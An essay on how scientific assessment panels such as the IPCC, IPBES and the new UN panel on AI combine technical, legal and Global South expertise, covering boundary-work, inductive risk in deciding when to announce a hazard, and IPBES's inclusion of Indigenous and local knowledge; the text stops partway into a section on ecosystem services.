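# How AI risk assessment panels combine technical, legal and Global South expertise

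## What an assessment panel does and why technical expertise is not enough

An assessment panel is a group of experts appointed by governments or an international organisation to judge and summarise existing research for decision-makers. It has no power to make rules. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988. Governments created a counterpart for biodiversity in 2012, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created one for artificial intelligence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its task is to report every year on the technology's risks, opportunities and impacts.

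People who build and test AI systems can tell an assessment panel what the systems do, but judging whether that is harmful, fair or lawful takes people with other training. People in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) may also judge these questions differently from people in the few places where companies build the largest models. Long before anyone proposed a panel on AI, sociologists and philosophers of science had explained much of why these contributions are hard to combine, mostly by studying environmental science, toxicology and a couple of American government offices.

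### Between the laboratory and the regulator

Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace the modern assessment panel to the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which the General Assembly founded in 1955. Experts from what are now 31 member states estimate how much ionising radiation people receive, where it comes from and what it does to them. The committee sets no dose limits itself, but the International Atomic Energy Agency and other bodies use its estimates to write standards. Velasco and colleagues credit this division of labour with keeping the committee trusted for nearly seventy years. They also see drawbacks, since the committee depends on others to act on its findings and its mandate leaves out economic costs and the benefits of the technology.

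A panel also differs from a research group, whose members gather data or run models and publish what they find. The climate panel's authors do no new research in that role. They rely on peer-reviewed publications, as the Swiss weather service MeteoSwiss explains, and they identify options without prescribing a policy. They judge which existing studies are sound, how far those studies agree, and how certain the findings are. For the panel's sixth assessment, nearly 800 experts reviewed more than 66,000 articles and received 200,000 comments on their drafts. The three resulting reports run to more than 8,000 pages, according to *Science for transformative change* (2024), an interview study of the panel's experts.

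Few ministers will read 8,000 pages, so the scientists also write a summary for policymakers, a much shorter document with the main findings. Governments only accept the chapters, meaning that they regard them as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view but do not discuss the wording (IPCC, 2024). They must approve the summary line by line. In plenary, the meeting of all member governments, delegates agree on each sentence in consultation with the scientists who drafted it. Governments in the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) also approve the summary and accept the chapters.

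De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* shows that the procedure is closer to diplomacy than to proofreading. A session usually takes a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing the authors on a podium. When a delegate asks for a change, the authors judge whether the chapters support it. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they form a "huddle" with the authors at the back of the room. If many do, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group led jointly by a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. Agreed wording goes back to the plenary and is accepted when nobody asks to speak. If no wording is acceptable to all, the governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or agree to delete the sentence.

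The authors hold something close to a veto, since changing the text against their will would expose the panel to severe criticism. Governments still press them hard to compromise, and a small group of countries dominates the discussion. More physics would not have settled two disputes that arose in the same round of reports. De Pryck retells an account by the philosopher John Broome, who helped write the panel's 2014 synthesis report. Delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice and cooperated only when the authors threatened to resign. Governments also fought over a graph of emissions by country income group, and several disliked what it implied for the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement.

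### Three kinds of expertise in one test

The same difficulty arises in AI on a much smaller scale. Suppose evaluators test a system that sorts job applications. They give it applications from 1,000 qualified people in each of two ethnic groups, and it wrongly rejects 40 from the first group and 80 from the second. Statisticians can say that chance would very rarely produce a gap this large. Engineers can say what in the training data probably caused it and whether the test applicants resemble the ones an employer will see. These judgments draw on technical expertise, which is knowledge of how a system works, what it can do and how likely its effects are.

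The evaluators cannot tell from any of this whether the result is acceptable. One person may hold that a system which fails one group twice as often is unjust regardless of anything else. Another may answer that the system leaves both groups better off, because the human recruiters wrongly rejected 60 and 150. Weighing those positions takes normative expertise, which is trained knowledge of what ought to count as harm, fairness or acceptable risk. People acquire it through work in ethics or human rights, for example. Legal expertise is the part of normative expertise that concerns what the law requires. A lawyer would point out that the European Union's AI Act treats employment as a high-risk use, so the developer has to take several steps before deployment. The lawyer might add that discrimination law can be stricter or more lenient about such a gap than some ethicists would be.

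In practice the division is messier, because somebody had to decide which ethnic groups to compare, and whether to compare them at all, before anyone ran the test. An evaluator in Boston may not think of caste, which may be the most important comparison for a system that screens applicants in India. A test that leaves out caste can be statistically sound and still miss the main harm.

### Who draws the line around science

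If technical work involves value choices, it matters who decides where the science stops. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, argued that scientists draw much of this boundary themselves, and that they draw it where it helps them. By "boundary-work" he meant the way they attribute selected qualities to science to set it apart from other activities, whether to extend their authority, shut out rivals or protect their independence. For example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed the hard facts of science when arguing against the clergy, and its pure theory when distinguishing it from engineering.

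Another of Gieryn's cases is a 1982 panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, which examined the Reagan administration's fear that open scientific publication was helping the Soviet military. Its members came from science, industry and government. They concluded that the government should leave university research unrestricted because it is basic and transmits knowledge, not recipes for building hardware. Elsewhere in their report, they argued that American technological leadership rests on this research and hinted that it deserved more money. The panel thus drew a sharp line between basic and applied work when it opposed government restrictions, but blurred that line when it wanted government funding. Gieryn did not accuse the members of bad faith, because science really is both pure and useful.

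When a panel's members say they are keeping to the science, it is fair to ask where they draw the line between science and politics, and who benefits from it. They may not have thought about it much. For *Science for transformative change*, sociologists at Örebro University in Sweden interviewed 18 of the climate panel's experts in 2020. All 18 drew a clear boundary between science and politics, but none explicitly defined either term. Only three came from the Global South, so the study is weak evidence of how experts from there see the boundary.

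Gieryn's account leaves a worry behind it, since a line that scientists can move is one that politicians can move as well. The political scientist David Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, thought that a certain kind of institution could hold it steady. He called it a boundary organisation: a body that stands between science and politics, includes people from both and answers to both. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, give it three defining features:

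- It gives people on both sides the opportunity, and sometimes an incentive, to make and use things that serve each side for its own purposes.
- People from both sides take part in it, along with professionals who mediate between them.
- It sits at the frontier between politics and science, with a separate line of accountability to each.

Guston's own example was the Office of Technology Transfer at the US National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research laboratories. Politicians wanted evidence that the research they funded was productive, and scientists wanted to get on with their work. The office's staff worked with patents and with cooperative agreements between the laboratories and private firms. Scientists could use a patent to establish who had made a discovery first or to earn money from it, and politicians could count patents. The staff first negotiated cooperative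 agreements one project at a time, then wrote a reusable model agreement. Each side could judge the office a success by its own standards.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to a panel on a contested risk. Both sides want patents, but one side may badly want to avoid a finding that a product is dangerous. Guston also pointed to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress and answered to both parties. Its analysts earned a reputation for neutrality, but the new Republican majority still abolished the office in 1995, largely to show that it was cutting spending. The participants in the workshop, held in December 1999, described their five case studies as a check on whether the idea was plausible, not as a formal test of it.

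Clark Miller, who contributed one of those studies, doubted that the idea fitted international bodies and published a longer version of the argument in 2001. His example was the committee that advises the parties to the UN climate convention on science and technology. Its members are government representatives with relevant expertise whose formal role is to give advice, but they behaved more like a legislative subcommittee. They collected advice from others, judged it, and argued over which decisions belonged to the climate panel, to national governments or to themselves.

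Miller's example is the counting of greenhouse gas emissions. Delegates had to decide what needed measuring and how best to measure it, and each choice mixed technical and normative judgement. The Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain had already objected, in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), to a count that treated methane from poor farmers' rice fields the same as carbon dioxide from cars in rich countries. On Miller's account, participants keep drawing, attacking, defending and moving the boundary as events go on. The committee also works by consensus, so any one country can stall an issue. Guston would have agreed that negotiation continues inside the organisation. He and Miller disagree over whether the organisation then presents a settled line to the outside, which seems a lot to expect of nearly two hundred governments.

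### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Even a panel with a settled position between science and politics may produce work that nobody uses. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied why this happens in four fields: water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, international agricultural research, and North Atlantic fisheries. They found that information tends to influence decisions only when its users see it as credible (scientifically sound), salient (relevant to the decision in front of them) and legitimate (produced by a fair process that took account of their interests). Their 2003 journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, reports the same finding.

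Credibility, relevance and legitimacy are all perceptions, and they vary with the audience. State officials may trust a survey of an aquifer because the state's best geologists carried it out, while a farmer living above it distrusts the survey because the geologists do not know the local ground. Failure on one count can undermine an assessment that does well on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review of the 1990s, addressed questions that were of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored its answers. In the climate panel's early years, participants from developing countries began to question its legitimacy because so few of the scientists came from countries like theirs.

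Making an assessment more relevant, credible or fair can weaken one of the other two qualities. If a panel lets officials help set its questions, the answers become more relevant, but outsiders may suspect political influence. If it keeps officials out to protect its scientific reputation, it may spend years on questions that don't bear on any decision. Opening the membership to more groups to be fairer can make the panel less credible to readers who think the new members have a stake in the outcome. It can also broaden the subject so much that the assessment no longer fits any one reader's decision.

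The three can also increase together. Cash and colleagues give the example of an assessment run mainly by northern scientists who then bring in colleagues from developing countries. The newcomers may supply missing knowledge, ask questions that more governments care about, and give more countries a stake in the result. Something similar happened in south-west Nebraska, where farmers and state managers chose the questions for a model of the aquifer, such as how a cap on pumping would affect the water level. Federal scientists built the model and put it through peer review, and local technicians measured the wells. An agricultural adviser and the manager of the water district passed messages between these groups. Several water districts in Texas lacked such links. By the late 1990s they were ready to regulate pumping but had no model that would persuade their farmers.

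The Texas comparison is suggestive, but the two places surely differed in more than their intermediaries. Cash and colleagues admit that they have no formula for the balance, and they don't quantify the thresholds below which people reject an assessment. They also measure an assessment's success by its influence, but a wrong assessment can still influence many governments.

### How much evidence is enough

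A panel also has to decide when the evidence for a hazard is strong enough to announce it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision is never purely scientific. Evidence does not prove a hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence to be strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much more assurance that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

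Elementary decision theory puts the point in numbers. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed hazard. A panel that announces the hazard runs an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, because the alarm may be false. A panel that stays silent runs an expected cost of p × C_M. Announcing is the better course when the first is smaller than the second, and rearranging gives

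p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the panel should announce a hazard when its probability is above 1/2. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/10. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of a hazard at 30%. If each mistake has a loss of 1, announcing has an expected loss of 0.7 and silence 0.3, so the panel should stay silent. If a miss has a loss of 9, silence has an expected loss of 2.7 and announcing still has 0.7, so the panel should announce the hazard on the same evidence.

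The formula assumes that someone can measure the harm from a false alarm and the harm from a miss on one scale, and that a correct decision does no harm. It also ignores who is harmed. For example, an AI tool for reading chest X-rays may miss some tumours. In a city with plenty of radiologists, a false alarm about the tool means that they go back to reading the X-rays themselves. In a district with none, it may mean that nobody reads the X-rays at all. If people there judged a false alarm to be three times as harmful as failing to warn about a real problem, their threshold for a warning would be 0.75. A panel that issues a single warning for the whole world has chosen between these thresholds, even if its members didn't notice.

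Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, proposed a way out in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same batch of vaccine may go to children or to pets, he pointed out, and no single standard of proof suits both. On this view, the panel reports "30%", the city and the district each apply their own threshold, and the people who will live with the outcome make the value judgments. This is good advice as far as it goes, and the climate panel partly follows it by attaching calibrated terms to its main findings. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%.

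Rudner had foreseen the reply. He argued that anyone who states a probability of 30% has already accepted the claim that 30% is the right figure. Jeffrey could answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it, and neither side can easily win that argument. Heather Douglas made a more practical case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of the cancer risk from dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours, because they had to classify borderline slides one way or the other. Toxicologists then had to estimate the effects of the low doses people encounter from the results of high laboratory doses, and had to choose between a model that includes a safe dose and one that does not. Each of these choices makes one kind of error more likely and the other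 less likely, and scientists must make them before they have a probability to report.

AI evaluators face almost the same problem Douglas described. Suppose they ask a model 100 questions about making a dangerous pathogen. Twenty answers would plainly help an attacker, 65 plainly would not, and 15 are partly right. The rate of dangerous answers is 20% or 35%, depending on how the graders classify the 15, so a government with a limit of 30% would permit the model in one case and block it in the other. The graders can publish both figures, which would satisfy much of what Jeffrey wanted, but a panel that reviews thousands of such studies cannot do the same for every choice in each one. Its members have to pick out the choices that matter to the people at risk, and engineers working alone will not recognise all of those.

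## How the biodiversity panel chooses its experts and works with Indigenous knowledge

The biodiversity panel, IPBES, has gone further than other assessment panels in including people who are not natural scientists. *Engaging diverse experts in a global environmental assessment* (Timpte, Montana and colleagues, 2018) traces this to the negotiations before the panel's founding in 2012. In Busan, South Korea, in 2010, governments made a balanced and inclusive knowledge base a condition of the new body. They later wrote rules that ask its expert groups to balance regions, genders and disciplines and to reflect "the diversity of knowledge systems that exist". This phrase refers mostly to Indigenous and local knowledge, which communities build up through long practice in a place and pass on, usually outside scientific journals. For example, a fisher may know where a species spawned forty years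 ago when no database has a record of it.

### Who picks the authors

The plenary funds IPBES, decides what it will assess and approves the results. Two smaller bodies work between plenary sessions. A ten-member bureau handles administration, and a committee of 25 experts, the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, is responsible for the science. This committee chooses the authors and oversees each report from the first outline to the last draft. Both bodies draw equally on the five regional groups of the UN: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and "Western Europe and Others", which includes the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

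IPBES also has task forces, including one on Indigenous and local knowledge. Under the terms of reference IPBES (2023) adopted, one of the task force's members co-chairs it with someone from the expert committee or the bureau. The committee and the bureau review all of the task force's work before it goes to the plenary. People from Indigenous and local organisations may attend as invited "resource persons".

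An assessment starts when governments submit topics. The expert committee and the bureau rank them by priority, a small group writes a scoping document listing the questions to answer, and the plenary decides whether to go ahead. After a call for nominations, the expert committee chooses the authors, who write drafts and revise them through two rounds of outside review. The plenary then approves the summary for policymakers and accepts the chapters. *Expertise for policy-relevant knowledge* (2023), a study of IPBES's training material for new authors, describes responsibility as passing back and forth between policy and science at each stage.

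Experts cannot apply without a sponsor, and governments control most nominations. Only governments can nominate people for the expert committee. Each region then puts forward five candidates, and the plenary elects them. IPBES (2017) promised to publish every nominee's curriculum vitae and nominating government, so outsiders can compare those who were elected with those who were not. For the author teams, organisations such as universities, conservation groups and UN agencies may also nominate people, but their candidates can fill no more than 20% of the places.

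### What the counts show

Montana and Borie (2015), in *IPBES and Biodiversity Expertise*, compared the first two expert committees, from 2013 and 2015. Every region has five seats, which guaranteed regional balance, but there was sometimes little competition for them. Eastern Europe put forward six people for its five seats in 2013. The Asia-Pacific governments could not agree on five names that year, so they nominated ten, in two groups that served a year each.

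Women made up 19 of the 89 candidates and 7 of the 25 members in 2013, and 29 of the 87 candidates and 9 of the members in 2015. In both years their share of members was slightly higher than their share of candidates, so the shortage began with the lists governments sent in.

The 2013 committee had two social scientists and two economists, and the 2015 committee had four social scientists and two economists. All six in 2015 came from the two European groups, while the 15 members from Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America and the Caribbean were ecologists and other natural scientists. Regional balance therefore did little to bring in people trained to study institutions or values. Montana and Borie sorted members by their most recent university training, which is a crude measure because a forester who has spent twenty years on village land rights would count as a natural scientist. To cover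 Indigenous and local knowledge, the 2013 committee relied on four natural scientists who had worked with local communities, and the 2015 committee had an anthropologist.

Timpte and colleagues did a similar count for the much larger author teams and task forces. By December 2015, IPBES had listed 1,021 experts outside the committee and the bureau. About 34% came from the Western group, 21% from Asia-Pacific, 18% from Latin America and the Caribbean, 17% from Africa and 10% from Eastern Europe. Ten countries supplied 42% of the government-nominated experts, led by France with 46 and Japan with 39. South Africa was the only African country in the top ten, and Brazil the only Latin American one. Another 22 countries had one expert each. Organisations had nominated about a quarter of all the experts, which is over their limit.

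Natural scientists dominated here too, with 80% of the 153 places in the groups that planned the regional and land degradation assessments, against 9% for economists and 4% for social scientists. The 635 nominations included only five identifiable lawyers, and four of them got places, so the selectors evidently wanted legal expertise but had few lawyers to choose from. The panel's categories did not include the humanities, which Timpte and colleagues list among the missing fields. Since ethics belongs to the humanities, much of the normative expertise relevant to biodiversity was probably missing as well.

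The figures for other groups are less reliable because IPBES did not at first require nominees to give their field of study. The field is known for only 143 of the 330 people selected in its first call, and 60% of those 143 were natural scientists.

The expert committee can only choose from the names it receives. In 2016 the plenary gave it a formal procedure for going back to governments when a group lacks a region, a gender or a discipline. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, passed on to its members the call for the global assessment, which asked for people from the humanities and representatives of Indigenous and local knowledge systems. This probably helped a little. But about 80% of the experts chosen in the first two calls had a PhD, and Timpte and colleagues point out that many of those from developing countries had earned it in Europe or the United States.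 Someone whose expertise comes from herding or fishing is unlikely to be on a ministry's list of biodiversity experts, and may never hear of the call.

### Mother Earth beside biodiversity

IPBES could not rely on membership alone, so it also worked on a common language. For its second plenary, in Antalya, Turkey, in December 2013, IPBES (2013) prepared preliminary principles for working with Indigenous and local knowledge. At the same session, governments adopted a conceptual framework, a one-page diagram of how people and nature affect each other. It has six boxes: nature, the benefits people get from it, the things people have built, institutions and other indirect causes of change, direct causes such as fishing or land clearance, and a good quality of life.

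Several boxes in the IPBES conceptual framework carry two sets of labels in different colours. In the box for nature, the scientific labels include "biodiversity" and "ecosystems", alongside "Mother Earth" and "systems of life". Another box pairs "ecosystem services" with "nature's gifts". IPBES later renamed that whole box "nature's contributions to people", which started a separate dispute. "Human well-being" appears next to "living in harmony with Mother Earth". The plain headings of the boxes are meant to make sense to everyone.

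Social scientists call a diagram like this a boundary object, which several groups can use together while each understands it in its own way. Dunkley, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Enabling the IPBES conceptual framework to work across knowledge boundaries*, accepted this purpose but thought IPBES had put too much weight on the freedom to interpret the diagram, compared with the information and working needs of its users. Putting "biodiversity" and "Mother Earth" in one box also risks suggesting that they mean the same thing, when biodiversity is a measure of variety and Mother Earth is, for many people in the Andes, a being to whom they owe something.

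### The multiple evidence base

The diagram also did not help when the two vocabularies led to different conclusions. For those cases, IPBES drew on the multiple evidence base, an idea that Maria Tengö of Stockholm University and her colleagues published in 2014. Scientists interested in local knowledge had often tested it by scientific methods and kept what passed. In the multiple evidence base, the people in each knowledge system check their own claims by their own standards, and the results are then presented side by side. BES-Net (2024), a UN-run network that supports national ecosystem assessments, advises countries to recognise each system "in its own right" and to avoid misrepresenting local knowledge.

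Suppose reindeer herders report that winters have become worse for their animals, while satellite data show that snow covers the ground for as many days as before. A biologist who judges the herders' report only by the satellite data will conclude that they are mistaken. With a multiple evidence base, the herders compare their observations among themselves, as they would before deciding where to take the herd, and the biologists check their instruments. When the two groups meet, they may find that rain now falls on the snow and freezes into a crust that the reindeer can't dig through to reach food, a change that data on snow cover don't show.

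Tengö and her colleagues later divided this work into five tasks. In the example, the herders and the biologists first set out what they know (mobilising) and explain it in terms the other group can follow (translating). They discuss where they agree and disagree (negotiating), write an account that keeps both contributions visible (synthesising), and make sure both the herders and the officials can use it (applying). In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Towards solving a key puzzle in the IPBES* (2017), Tengö compares the process to weaving, in which each thread keeps its integrity while becoming part of a larger pattern.

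In the reindeer example, both groups turn out to be right. Sometimes they will contradict each other, and the multiple evidence base has no rule for deciding between them. Members of a community may also disagree about its own checks. Elders may disagree with younger people, for instance, or men with women. An assessment panel that has to state a finding can't always leave the different accounts separate.

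### The 2017 approach, step by step

In March 2017, governments meeting in Bonn adopted IPBES's *Approach to recognizing and working with indigenous and local knowledge* (2017), which distinguishes three groups. Indigenous and local knowledge *holders* have knowledge from their own communities. Indigenous and local knowledge *experts* also come from those communities but know about such knowledge more broadly, and they may be holders too. *Experts on* Indigenous and local knowledge may come from anywhere, so an anthropologist from Paris can be one. Author teams should have appropriate representation of the last two groups, but the approach sets no minimum number for either, so a chapter could have an expert on Indigenous and local knowledge and no Indigenous author.

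IPBES works with Indigenous and local knowledge throughout an assessment. During scoping, experts and communities agree on questions, which generally concern how communities help look after nature, what undermines their contributions, and which policies would strengthen them. Once the plenary has approved the assessment, the chapter authors who deal with Indigenous and local knowledge form a liaison group. The group is responsible for refining the questions, gathering the material and making sure the report reflects it. IPBES can also put out a call for contributions, through which communities and researchers send in reports, case studies and other sources.

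At dialogue workshops, members of the liaison group meet community representatives to discuss the assessment's scope or drafts. Communities can also comment on drafts in writing during the review. After the plenary approves the report, IPBES is supposed to take the findings back to the communities in a usable form. Throughout, it seeks free, prior and informed consent "as appropriate". Such consent means that people agree beforehand to the use of their knowledge, understand what that use will be, and can refuse.

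Authors may draw on songs, dances, rituals and artworks as well as written sources, as long as the material is recorded, accessible and citable. IPBES does no new research, so it relies on partners to document unrecorded knowledge, and much of that knowledge is still left out. The governments called the approach a first step and named several difficulties in the text, including how to bring local knowledge up to a global scale while its own community still validates it.

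### The global assessment of 2019

The first big test was the global assessment of biodiversity, which began in 2016 and went to the plenary in May 2019. A core team of 145 experts wrote it, with text from another 310 contributing authors, and they reviewed about 15,000 references. Many people know it for its estimate that about a million species face extinction.

The approach came a year too late for the scoping, so IPBES held no scoping dialogue with communities. The assessment still had a liaison group and a call for contributions, both firsts for IPBES, and produced material specially for communities. The task force's own *Review of the inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge in IPBES* (Athayde, Cariño and colleagues, 2023) counts one dialogue workshop of a day or longer organised for this assessment. Some assessment authors count eight dialogues, so the total depends on which meetings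 qualify.

The summary for policymakers draws on indicators that Indigenous peoples and local communities developed and used themselves, and 72% of these showed continuing deterioration in the parts of nature that matter to them. This finding could hardly have come from satellite images or species databases. The summary also reports that nature is generally declining less rapidly on Indigenous peoples' land than elsewhere, which gave governments reason to treat these communities as successful managers of nature as well as people who suffer from its loss. It adds that nature is still declining on this land, along with the knowledge of how to manage it.

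Athayde and colleagues also counted the sentences in each summary that specifically discuss Indigenous peoples, local communities or their knowledge. The growth looks rather less steep in the last column, which divides that count by the length of the summary.

| Assessment | Year | Dialogue workshops | Specific sentences | Per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollinators | 2016 | 1 | 28 | 2.2 |
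| Four regional assessments | 2018 | 1–2 each | 25–30 each | 1.6–2.4 |
| Land degradation | 2018 | 0 | 25 | 1.5 |
| Global assessment | 2019 | 1 | 70 | 2.9 |
| Sustainable use of wild species | 2022 | 3 | 105 | 5.5 |
| Values of nature | 2022 | 3 | 70 | 3.9 |

The global assessment had two and a half times as many sentences about communities as the pollinator assessment, but its summary was nearly twice as long. The density of these sentences rose much more in 2022, when IPBES held three workshops for each assessment. The workshops may well have helped, but the subjects also differ, and a report on hunting, fishing and gathering would probably mention communities often in any case. A sentence about communities also doesn't show that any of them supplied its content.

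### Translation into scientific form

The 72% figure also illustrates what critics object to. People in many places had noticed particular changes, each with its own history and meaning. The summary turns these into indicators that trend up or down, and then into a percentage. Governments can use a percentage, but it leaves out why an animal's disappearance mattered to the people who noticed it and what they thought had caused it.

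Löfmarck and Lidskog (2017), in *Bumping against the boundary*, analysed the panel's central documents from before the 2017 approach. They called IPBES unprecedented and ambitious but identified four weaknesses. It struggled to combine open collaboration with the structure a scientific report requires, and it tended to avoid subjects likely to cause conflict. It often treated scientific and local knowledge as easy to tell apart, although many people use both, and it had not worked out how to validate claims across knowledge systems. The 2017 approach addresses some of these weaknesses, mainly by leaving validation to the community and asking authors to describe differing understandings, but the difficulty of fitting open collaboration into a scientific report remained.

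According to *Expertise for policy-relevant knowledge*, new IPBES authors learn in training to fit their material into the conceptual framework and to attach a level of confidence to each finding. The level depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how far the sources agree. A finding is "well established" when many good sources agree, "established but incomplete" when a few do, "unresolved" when many disagree, and "inconclusive" when there is little evidence. Suppose one valley's farmers have watched a wild bee for six generations and agree that it has moved uphill. Within the valley, this is about as well tested as a claim can be, but in a global report it may be a single source. A careful author could note that the claim is local and has passed the community's own checks, though none of the four standard terms conveys this.

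Fourteen experts who worked on the global assessment, seven administrators and two members of government delegations gave interviews about it in 2019 and 2020. One author recalled advice to search scientific databases and not to focus on "grey" literature, such as the reports of community organisations. Another thought the selection process favoured scientists with strong publication records because scientists chose the authors. The advice on sources seems to conflict with the 2017 approach, which allows grey literature and songs to count as evidence. The interviewees were a small part of a large team, so it is unclear how widely authors followed this advice.

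Even people who get onto a team may find it hard to work in their own way. Scholars who build models and scenarios of biodiversity gained a lasting place in IPBES during its first work programme, partly because they could draw on resources inside and outside the panel to sustain their specialism. Most Indigenous organisations have no comparable resources. Athayde and colleagues report that authors who worked with Indigenous and local knowledge often had to justify their methods to other authors in the same chapter, and that this extra work may discourage Indigenous scholars from joining. They also note that authors from outside the communities often interpret the material through a "scientific lens". Because this account comes from the panel's own task force, it is strong evidence that the critics are at least partly right.

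### The case for the panel, and what it has changed

IPBES has a reasonable defence for requiring written sources. During the line-by-line approval, an author may have only a few seconds, late at night, to decide whether the evidence supports a delegate's change, and a hostile government can have a sentence removed if it has no written source behind it. Findings that appear in a form officials recognise can also be useful to Indigenous and local communities. The Indigenous and local participants whom Athayde and colleagues surveyed reported using the assessments in their own work at local, national and international levels, and rated the summaries for policymakers as very useful.

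In the same survey, authors said that dialogue workshops worked "highly effectively", having Indigenous and local authors "somewhat effectively", and artworks, songs and poems "slightly effectively". Community participants rated most parts of the process "good" but participation in the plenary "neither good nor bad". Only 16 community members and 18 authors replied, all of them already involved with IPBES, so the results leave out communities that had never heard of the panel or had given up on it.

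IPBES has changed its practice since 2019. Both 2022 assessments had a dialogue during scoping and a full cycle of three workshops. A team of Indigenous scholars and other specialists from the Global South also worked on one chapter of the assessment of nature's values. Members of that team described the experience in *Making Room for Meaningful Inclusion of Indigenous and Local Knowledge* (2025) and recommended that future assessments actively involve communities and their knowledge systems. For a newer assessment, on monitoring biodiversity, IPBES's *Report of the first Indigenous and local knowledge dialogue workshop* (2025) prints the consent document in an annex, so outsiders can check what participants agreed to.

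Money is still a problem because many community members have no employer who will pay for the time they spend on an assessment, and IPBES pays no travel costs for experts from the Western group of countries. That rule makes much more sense for a professor in Toronto than for a Sámi herder or an Aboriginal ranger. Respondents to the task force's survey suggested finding other funds for these community members. They also proposed an expert on Indigenous and local knowledge in every chapter, an advisory group of community members for each assessment, and an assessment based solely on such knowledge.

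The panel's assessment of transformative change, which governments approved in December 2024, is a harder test because it concerns the overhaul of economies and institutions. It included three dialogues with Indigenous and local representatives. *Knowing and unknowing transformative change* (Turnhout, Bridgewater and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by people who worked on the assessment, judged the results mixed. The reports from the dialogues were helpful and informed the text. But contributors worried that the process paid attention to Indigenous people mainly when they followed traditional livelihoods, and did not separate their land management from the beliefs about the world behind it. Non-Indigenous small farmers, artists and youth movements had no comparable process. Some of the experts proposed structured dialogues with such groups from an early stage, but were strongly discouraged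 on the ground that this was incompatible with established procedures.

Turnhout and colleagues also describe a disagreement over the team's database of cases of transformative change. Some experts argued that whether a case counts as transformative depends on who is judging, and wanted the database to include competing interpretations. The finished database leaves out this disagreement and presents each case as a plain example. Turnhout and colleagues add that others discouraged them from discussing the report's limitations at length, because this might undermine the report. They were on one side of these arguments, and a co-chair might describe the arguments differently, but they include lead authors and coordinating lead authors, who would have known the process well.

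Part of the problem lies in the published literature, before any panel meets. Members of the team searched the literature on who drives transformative change and found that about 30% of it referred to business, 12% to local communities and 2.1% to Indigenous peoples. An assessment that accurately summarises this literature will reproduce the imbalance unless it also draws on other sources.

The diversity in the chapters is often lost when authors condense them into key messages. SwedBio's *Synthesise while acknowledging diverging evidence* notes that Indigenous and local knowledge contributed to the 2016 pollinator assessment, but its holders did not help produce the summary for policymakers. By informal custom, only the co-chairs and coordinating lead authors write the summary, so most of the people who know the local material are absent. At the panel's twelfth plenary, which approved an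 assessment of business and biodiversity, delegates from the research network Future Earth thought that the summary had benefited from diverse knowledge systems. Future Earth's *Bridging Knowledge and Action* says this made the summary more legitimate and relevant. This is the view of sympathetic observers, and it does not establish how much of the original knowledge the summary kept.

Tengö, Díaz-Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the task of synthesis when weaving knowledge systems for biodiversity assessments*, consider synthesis the hardest of the five tasks in weaving knowledge systems. The team includes Indigenous and non-Indigenous participants in three IPBES assessments. They suggest that reports include both majority and minority messages where sources conflict, so that views without general agreement are not lost. They also want more leadership by Indigenous and local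 people, and money for communities to practise their knowledge for their own purposes. In Stockholm Resilience Centre's *International biodiversity day* (2026), they call the guidance timely for the second global assessment, which had just started. Governments would still have to approve any minority message in the assessment's summary, and some might find it easier to delete it.

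## The biodiversity panel's dispute over how to describe the value of nature

In 2018 scientists in and around the biodiversity panel, IPBES, argued publicly over the term "ecosystem services", which is part of the panel's name. An ecosystem service is a benefit that people get, directly or indirectly, from a working ecosystem, such as clean water from a forested hillside. The biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich introduced the term in 1981, and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international review that began in 2001, made it popular. Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist, chaired that review and later chaired IPBES. He told the journalist Ehsan Masood that ecologists had deliberately adopted economic language because they wanted politicians to listen (Masood 2018, *The Battle for the Soul of Biodiversity*, *Nature*).

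### Nature as a supplier

Researchers who use the idea usually treat an ecosystem as a stock of capital and its services as a flow from that stock, like interest. Ecologists estimate how much of a service the ecosystem supplies, and economists put a price on it. Suppose a company wants to clear a town's mangrove forest for a shrimp farm that would earn $2 million. Ecologists find that the trees weaken storm waves about as much as a sea wall would, and engineers estimate that the wall would cost $3 million. The town can now make a financial case to a finance ministry for keeping the forest.

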